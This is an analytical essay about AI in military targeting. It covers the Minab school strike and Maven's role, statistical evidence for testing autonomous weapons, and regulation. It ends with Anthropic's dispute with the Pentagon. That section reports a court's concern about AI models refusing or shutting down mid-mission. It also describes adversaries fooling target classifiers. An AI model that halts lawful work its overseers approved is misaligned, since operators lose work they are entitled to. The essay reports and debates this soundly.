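On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three impacts, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved the children. Other accounts mention two missiles. The military's preliminary inquiry found that the United States was responsible, though Trump said in June that he did not think so.

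The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence separated it from the base by 2016. Satellite pictures showed three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to military headquarters, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command used that label to set the missile's coordinates.

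All the main accounts accept that the data were out of date. They disagree about which check should have caught the error.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, emphasizes the databases. It says that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry in the database. The database's replacement is years behind schedule.

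Another account puts more blame on commanders. Three sources told CNN that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", set aside repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The warnings were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a third account, from Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. The inquiry found three failures: outdated intelligence, deep cuts to civilian-harm staff, and too much reliance on Maven under time pressure. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag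 old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The feature shows that such a check was technically possible, though adding it is not an admission of fault.

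Other officials blamed people, and told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base had probably been on a target list people had compiled over many years, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Those reviewers could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

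These accounts are more consistent than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, so the error did not start with AI. The same kind of mistake happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. But relying on software to catch a stale entry is also a human decision, and it can help cause such a mistake even when the software works as designed. Erfan's headline goes further than the article's findings, where reliance on AI is one of three failures.

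CNN's sources say the software displayed warnings, while Bloomberg's say staff expected Maven to raise an alarm and it did not. Both accounts could be right if the warnings appeared in a different program, or if they only flagged a file as old. A warning about age would probably have appeared on many targets that day, and people tend to override warnings that usually turn out not to matter. A message that this building now had a playground would have been much harder to dismiss.

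The Pentagon's inquiry might settle this once it is published. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). Until the Pentagon releases it, the account of over-reliance on Maven rests on anonymous officials.

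The death toll is uncertain too. An Associated Press investigation reported in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) found no complete list of the dead. In March, an American official told NPR that the strike had killed at least 165 civilians (Michigan Public, 2026).

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | The New Arab | 168 children and 14 teachers |
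| Iranian officials | The New York Times | At least 175, most of them children |
| NPR | Michigan Public | At least 165 civilians |
| Bloomberg | Erfan | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Los Angeles Times | The Decoder | An estimated 120 children |

### Which errors the decision rules would have caught

Firing thresholds, abstention rules and calibration would each have helped in only some of these cases. Somalia is missing from the table because the published figures do not include the cause of each death.

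| Case | Stricter threshold | Rule for abstaining | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | Only if the analysts' confidence had been accurate | Yes, if ambiguous behaviour had led to an independent check | Yes, for the analysts' own judgements |
| Barisha | Yes, if it applied to "hostile" and not just to "vehicle" | Yes, if there was time to wait | Not for the vehicle detector |
| Minab | No, because the database entry expressed no doubt | Yes, if an old label triggered it | Yes, for the database entries |

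An abstention rule had the most to offer at Minab, because the target was a building and would not move during a recheck. At the invented rate of change used earlier, a label last checked ten years ago has an 18 per cent chance of being wrong. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, firing on that label has an expected loss equal to about 18 missed targets. A recheck that is a tenth as bad as a missed target would be far better, and even if the delay meant losing the target, the loss would be only one missed target.

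The rule would have to block the strike, though, because by CNN's account the planners already had warnings and ignored them. A block would delay many lawful strikes, so commanders with a deadline would press for exceptions. An army can reduce that pressure by rechecking old entries in peacetime.

Calibration at Minab would have required measuring how often the database was right, which better image recognition could not do. The DIA could draw 300 entries at random and have analysts check each one against new evidence. If 15 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5 per cent, give or take two and a half percentage points. By sampling entries of different ages separately, the DIA could also estimate how much planners should trust an old one.

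In Kabul, the analysts' confidence was badly calibrated. An air force could record how confident its analysts are before each strike and compare this with what investigators later find. If only 70 per cent of the vehicles they called reasonably certain targets turned out to be targets, commanders could allow for that in later decisions. Investigators would also have to examine apparent successes honestly, since the military initially counted Kabul as a success.

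None of these rules would protect people near a correctly identified target, and harm to such people accounts for half or more of the incidents in all three sets of figures. Lewis and Ilachinski describe Afghan cases in which aircraft kept attacking after the troops they were defending were out of danger, and others in which a second strike hit people who had come to help the victims of the first. Preventing such harm would require limits on when to attack and a new look at the scene before each strike.

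### The case that AI can reduce the harm

AI can still help with both kinds of error. Lewis and Ilachinski applied their proposed alerts, such as a warning that someone has walked into the target area, to the Kabul strike and concluded that several might have helped avert it. An alert about the child in the video is the obvious example, although with two minutes left, someone would have had to act on it at once.

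Minab makes an even better case for automated checks. The school had a public presence online, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in a search of Iranian business listings. Software could compare every target with current satellite pictures and public maps, then send mismatches to an analyst. It would only need to detect that something had changed, without recognising a school with certainty.

Most such alerts would be false, but a false alert here does little harm. Suppose a list has 1,000 fixed targets, ten of which are now civilian buildings. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would produce 108 alerts, of which one in 12 is correct. If each alert takes an analyst an hour to resolve, 108 hours of work would prevent nine strikes on civilian buildings.

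The main objection is that the technology also increases the number of strikes. If software halves the share of strikes that harm civilians from 10 to 5 per cent, but the force carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of harmful strikes rises from 10 to 15. Defenders could reply that faster targeting shortens the war or replaces less accurate shelling. That may be true in some campaigns, but it needs separate evidence. Both the rate of harm per strike and the total matter, because an army that publishes only the rate could report progress while killing more civilians.

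New software should also be compared with measures that have reduced civilian harm without AI, and not only with doing nothing. In Iraq, American forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys in the first half of 2005, and the number dropped significantly after they changed their tactics. In January 2011, CNA noticed that the rate of civilian harm was rising in several types of operation in Afghanistan, and it fell again after headquarters responded.

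For a fair test, every strike needs a record of whether AI proposed or checked the target, how confident the software and reviewers were, which rules applied and how long the review took. Investigators should then examine a random sample of strikes, including apparent successes, without knowing which used AI. They should also follow up some rejected targets. Otherwise, the selective-labels problem hides cases in which the software or its users were too cautious.

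Researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20 to 15 per cent. Somalia had too few, with 64 strikes before and 153 after. The Iran campaign, with 13,000 targets, could supply enough strikes, but only if some of them did not use Maven and were otherwise similar. Commanders could arrange such a comparison by introducing a new alert in some headquarters a few months before others, while keeping the same strike rules in all of them.

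The Pentagon could test the checking software more quickly, and without putting anyone at risk, by running it on archived target lists with only the information available at the time. It could then count how many known mistakes the software catches and how many sound targets it flags. The list for 28 February would be a good first test, unless the developers have already tuned the software to find the school.

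## What evidence could justify autonomy in lethal decisions

When software only checks a target list, people still decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon may have no reviewer after launch, so the case for using one has to rest on evidence collected beforehand. That case has four premises:

1. Testers know how often the weapon attacks the wrong thing.
2. The error rate will be the same where the force uses the weapon.
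3. The error rate meets an acceptable standard.
4. Meeting that standard is enough to let the weapon attack without a further human decision.

### Is the error rate known?

As with abstaining classifiers, if a weapon encounters n non-targets and attacks none, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate is no higher than about 3/n. A weapon with a false-positive rate of q has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of attacking none of them, which is 5 per cent when q is about 3/n. In the road search, 95 per cent precision required a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000. Confirming that rate takes about 60,000 encounters with non-targets if the weapon makes no errors, and more if it makes any.

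| Errors during the test | Encounters needed to confirm a rate below 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 60,000 |
| 1 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | about 126,000 |

A weapon whose error rate only just meets the requirement has a 5 per cent chance of getting through the 60,000-encounter test without an error. A weapon with a tenth of that error rate has a 74 per cent chance. Designers therefore have to aim for an error rate well below the one they want to prove.

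Testers can count engagements instead. If the weapon makes 59 correct engagements in a row, its precision is at least 95 per cent, again with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent precision, it needs 299. On roads where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, software that catches 95 per cent of launchers has to examine about 62,000 vehicles to make 59 correct engagements, so this is nearly the same test with a different unit of count. Adding launchers would again make the test quicker, but it would no longer measure precision on ordinary roads.

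A drone that examined 10,000 vehicles a day could examine 60,000 in a week, with its weapon disabled and its software recording which ones it would have attacked. Investigators would then have to identify only the 60 or so vehicles it chose, plus a sample of the others to estimate how many launchers it missed.

Older weapons needed less evidence of this kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that systems such as Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced an output. They can also test a rule at its limits, for example with objects flying just above and below a speed cut-off. Engineers don't write the rules in a neural network, so testers have to rely much more on counting its errors. Traceable rules can still produce errors, as when Patriot's classified two friendly jets as missiles.

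### Will it hold where the weapon is used?

The 3/n formula assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the population the weapon will encounter. Trials at one test range are not independent, because they reuse the same vehicles on the same ground, often in the same weather. Suppose the 60,000 encounters are really 600 vehicles filmed 100 times each. If the software spares a tractor in one picture, it will probably spare it in the next, so the second picture adds little. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that such a test is worth is:

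N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of encounters, m is the number of encounters per vehicle, and ρ measures how similar results from the same vehicle are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different vehicles) to 1 (always the same).

| ρ | Independent trials the test is worth | Error rate it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | above 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 | about 5,500 | above 1 in 1,800 |
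| 0.5 | about 1,200 | above 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 600 | above 1 in 200 |

The number of test sites limits the evidence, just as the number of trials does. If an army tests the weapon at ten sites, chosen at random from all the places it might fight, and the weapon works at every one, it could still fail at up to 26 per cent of such places, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 sites without a failure, and an army can't choose test sites at random from enemy territory. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be the wrong test for another. The briefing is about decision support, but the warning applies at least as strongly to a weapon that nobody supervises.

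An enemy who adapts is harder to account for, because the formula assumes that errors happen by chance. If the enemy learns that the software ignores lorries with blue tarpaulins, it can cover its launchers with them. An enemy who wants to discredit the attacker could disguise a bus as a launcher. An error that happened once in a million test encounters can then happen every day. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adds hacking and false signals to these tactics and concludes that autonomous weapons are "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. Once the enemy changes tactics in a way that affects recognition, the old trials no longer establish the current error rate and the count has to start again.

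A software update also resets the count, because the program that passed the test is no longer the one in the weapon. Engineers can replay old recordings through the new version in hours, but this is a valid test only if the developers have never used those recordings. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 60,000 encounters, and each version has a true error rate of 1 in 20,000 and makes its mistakes independently of the others. The chance that at least one version passes by luck is 64 per cent, and the team will choose that version. A separate organisation should therefore keep the final test recordings secret and replace them after use.

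The *Rolling text* (2025) from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) asks states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. It also asks them to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits by learning during use.

### What an adequate evidence file would contain

The evidence file should begin with the conditions of use: target types, sensor, viewing angles, weather, terrain, size of the area, hours of operation and number of attacks. The weapon should be unable to fire outside those conditions, because it has not been tested there. The UN experts' text also lists limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. These limits make the error rate easier to estimate and cap the harm if the estimate is wrong.

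The test also needs realistic proportions of non-targets that are easily mistaken for targets, with each kind counted separately. If only 600 of the 60,000 non-targets are fuel tankers and similar lorries, a test with no errors limits the error rate on those lorries to 1 in 200. In a depot where they make up half the non-targets, the overall rate could then be as high as 1 in 400, although the limit across all the test's non-targets was 1 in 20,000.

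The file should also report calibration in each condition, specifically how often identifications in the top band of confidence are correct, because the weapon fires only at objects in that band. Four kinds of weather, three viewing angles and two kinds of ground make 24 combinations. Confirming 99 per cent precision in each would take about 7,200 engagements in total, all of them correct. Pooling the results could hide poor performance in one combination. If the weapon made no errors in 23 combinations but was wrong 24 per cent of the time in the last one, its average precision would still be 99 per cent.

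Testers should also check how the weapon responds to inputs it was not trained on. People outside the development team should choose these inputs, such as a burnt-out wreck, a bus covered in scaffolding, or images from a cracked lens or a failing sensor. The useful measure is the share of these inputs that the weapon attacks. A weapon that labels half of them "unknown" and attacks one in ten of the rest still attacks 5 per cent of the total. The same tests should cover what the weapon does when the radio link fails or time runs out.

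Finally, the file needs a plan for monitoring the weapon in use and a rule for withdrawing it. Suppose tests support 99 per cent precision, and the army reviews each batch of 50 engagements and suspends the weapon if two or more were wrong. A weapon that is 99 per cent precise would trigger the rule in about 9 per cent of batches, and one whose error rate had risen to 10 per cent would trigger it in 97 per cent. The rule also depends on investigators recognising wrongful engagements. If they recognised only half, the 97 per cent would fall to 72 per cent.

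The army can monitor the weapon's abstention rate without investigating anything. If the weapon abstained on 5 per cent of objects in testing but abstains on 20 per cent in the field, something has changed. This check doesn't catch a classifier that is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's experimental program was in 2021, so the army still needs the investigations.

ARI proposes a version of this file for American weapons. Before awarding a contract, the Pentagon would have to see a standard document listing the tests, training data, known failures and appropriate uses. The timing is sensible because a design is much easier to reject before production starts.

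### Three weapons, three burdens of proof

The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the weapon's task. The next table uses invented base rates and cost ratios. Each weapon flags 95 per cent of real targets, and a flag is the only evidence it has. As before, W is the cost of a wrongful engagement and M is the cost of a missed target.

| | Ship's gun against missiles | Loitering weapon hunting radars | Drone seeking fighters in a town |
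|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets among objects examined | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Cost ratio W/M | 1/20 | 9 | 99 |
| Highest false-positive rate at which firing pays | 19 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 1 in 21,000 |
| Error-free non-targets needed | about 15 | about 250 | about 62,000 |
| Can testers find out what each object was? | Nearly always | Usually | Rarely |

The ship's gun is the easiest case. A missed missile could kill 40 sailors, and a missile's speed and course are hard to confuse with a civilian aircraft's or vessel's. A navy would be foolish to accept the break-even rate of 19 per cent, because the ship would then shoot down about 19 friendly jets for every missile and kill as many people as it saved. Even if the navy demanded a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need only about 3,000 trials without an error. It could run them by leaving the gun unloaded and recording when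 it would have fired at friendly aircraft flying past. The Gettysburg's crew mistook returning jets for missiles, so the trials should include friendly jets approaching at night with broken transponders.

Weapons that hunt radars are also decades old. Israel's Harpy circles over an area, listens for a radar and dives on it. Military radars have distinctive signals, which engineers can record in a library. Missing a radar usually does little harm because another weapon can attack it later, so the force can require a close match before the weapon attacks. But the signal is no evidence about who is nearby. An enemy can park the radar beside a hospital, or broadcast a false signal from a place the attacker would never want to hit. The commander has to deal with these risks before launch by choosing an area with nobody in it and a short flight time, such as an hour over empty desert rather than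 a day over a province.

For the drone in the town, establishing which of the 62,000 people were really civilians would be harder than running the trials, because often nobody knows. Testers could hire actors to play farmers and fighters, but the actors would behave as the testers imagine such people do. Wounded and surrendering people are hard to stage realistically, and testers would have to guess the base rate. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, because a person's status can change between the weapon's activation and the strike.

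Current practice roughly follows this order. According to the ICRC, forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person supervising. Mines, which are crude autonomous weapons, are the exception, and forces have used them with far fewer restrictions and terrible results.

### Which standard should the weapon meet?

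The cost formula supplies one standard, but people disagree about W and M. A more popular proposal is that the machine should do at least as well as a human. How demanding that is depends on the human, since a rested analyst with an hour to spare is harder to match than a tired crew with a broken transponder system. If the radio link works, the fair comparison is with a trained person using the same software, because the army could use that arrangement instead.

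The human error rate that the machine has to beat is also unknown, because friendly-fire records don't include the total number of engagements. If human crews were right in 90 per cent of their engagements and the machine in 95 per cent, a new comparison would need about 430 engagements by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to count missed targets, because otherwise a machine that attacked only the most obvious targets would easily outscore the crews.

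A practical advantage of a human standard is that an army can test software against it without firing. The army can run the software silently beside human crews, on the same pictures, and have investigators judge both. If the software did better in the conditions where the army wanted to use it, that would be strong evidence for autonomy, and I see no good statistical reason to dismiss that evidence merely because the software still made mistakes.

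### Is meeting the standard enough?

Some people think no evidence could justify letting a machine decide to kill. Their best argument about dignity concerns the way a person dies, so it doesn't depend on the error rate. It holds that being killed by a machine that matches bodies to a profile wrongs even a lawful target, because the machine, unlike a human, can't understand what a life is or refuse to kill. A second argument is that the law addresses its duties to the people who plan or decide on an attack, and some of those duties, such as weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, require judgement rather than recognition. A third is that nobody may be at fault when the weapon makes a mistake. If a commander launches a properly tested weapon that is known to be wrong 1 per cent of the time, and it kills a family, everyone may have followed the rules.

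These arguments are stronger against some weapons than others. The dignity argument has little to do with a gun that shoots down missiles. Its proponents also have to explain why a shell fired at unseen soldiers is acceptable, and they usually answer that a gunner at least chose that place and that moment. The ICRC says that a human always makes the decision to launch, so the argument about judgement depends on whether that person can foresee enough about the strikes to judge them. A named officer can partly solve the blame problem by signing the evidence file and answering for its quality, but a signature doesn't make anyone guilty of a risk that everybody accepted.

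Anyone who holds this view has to accept that if a machine really did kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it would mean more civilian deaths. This doesn't refute the view, since opponents of torture can rationally support a ban while accepting that it could lead to deaths.

The ICRC takes a middle position and accepts autonomy within tight limits. An ICRC expert quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) said the organisation wants to ban only those autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it argues that the commander must be able to judge every possible strike when activating the weapon, across the whole area and period of its use. This is possible only if the area is small, the period is short and the targets' status won't change, as with warships. The ICRC contrasts such targets with a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning but has returned to civilian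 use by the time of the strike.

What the ICRC would accept as predictability is less clear. It says that using a weapon whose output the user can't understand, predict or explain is as bad as firing blind, and it doubts that probability distributions are good enough for complex swarms. But commanders already rely on statistics when they use unguided bombs, because they can predict how the misses will be spread but not exactly where a bomb will land. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a well-measured error rate is different. I think the best answer is that a classifier's error rate goes out of date much faster, because an enemy is trying to fool the classifier, whereas the spread of a bomb's misses stays fairly stable.

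The middle position also has a military drawback. ARI calls jammed communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because without it a drone that loses its link becomes useless. ARI adds that mistakes are also most dangerous in this situation, since nobody can call the drone back. An army whose enemy jams its radios may find the ICRC's limits very hard to accept.

The third view is that software only has to match or beat humans, because a mistaken strike does the same harm to a family whether a person or a program chose the car. If software halves the number of such mistakes, people who insist on a human decision are accepting the deaths of strangers for the sake of a principle. Supporters of this view also see a double standard, because no army tests its soldiers on 60,000 vehicles, and crews and analysts using human judgement made the errors in Iraq, Kabul and the Red Sea.

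I find the moral part of this argument persuasive for weapons that attack objects, but I find the factual part mostly unproven. An army can trust a new soldier with less testing because it has long experience of how people behave and fail in unfamiliar situations. It has no such experience of a new network, and a thousand copies of the network will share its faults. No one has published side-by-side trials showing that a machine beats a well-equipped human at finding fighters in a town.

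The disagreement matters less for that drone than it seems to. People who object on principle would ban it, and so would the ICRC. People who would accept human-level performance don't have the evidence their own view requires. The three views lead to different decisions about weapons like an anti-tank drone over a battlefield with some farm traffic, where trials are possible and the results might be good.

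### What governments require in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the 2023 American directive on autonomy in weapons, still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with more detailed requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

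The repository may be the most valuable item, because near misses reveal a fault before anyone dies of it.

The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". This is the right test, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A much smaller office would probably struggle to run trials in 24 combinations of weather, angle and ground, and repeat them after each update. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

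ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a marked ambulance, but it is far too short to check a doubtful target. There is also some risk that the legal minimum would become the usual time allowed.

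International rules are further away. UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for weakening the language.

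The experts' draft report from July 2026 is the best guide to what a treaty might require. It would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls for testing in "realistic and variable" environments and for target selection that is "adequately predictable and reliable". Each state would still decide whether "adequately" requires 59 error-free engagements or 299. Any number would be easy to criticise, but without one a state can call almost any test adequate.

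The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses the draft as a basis for negotiation and asks for two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which earlier versions of the draft contained, would limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Both additions would rule out the uses for which good evidence is hardest to get.

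### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most public argument about evidence in 2026 has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the weapons because of reliability, saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic accepts partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and US forces reportedly used Claude inside Maven to help choose targets in Iran, according to Human Rights Watch. The company therefore distinguishes between using AI to propose a target and letting AI attack one.

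Anthropic's claim is about the error rate, and better evidence could change it. Anthropic was not arguing that a machine must never kill. The claim is also about general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a radar-hunting weapon that compares signals with a library of known ones.

Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting to control the military personally. It is reasonable to ask why a company should decide which lawful weapons a country may have, since an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers for its wars. But a use that is lawful in principle may still depend on software that doesn't work well enough, and calling the purpose lawful doesn't reveal an unknown error rate.

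In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

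Anthropic and the Pentagon mean different things by reliability. Anthropic worries that a model will attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon worries that it will stop when soldiers need it. The costs of these errors are W and M, respectively. A good trial would measure how often the model picks the wrong target and how often it refuses or shuts down during a lawful mission. Anthropic says the Pentagon did not accept its offer to work together on making the systems more reliable.
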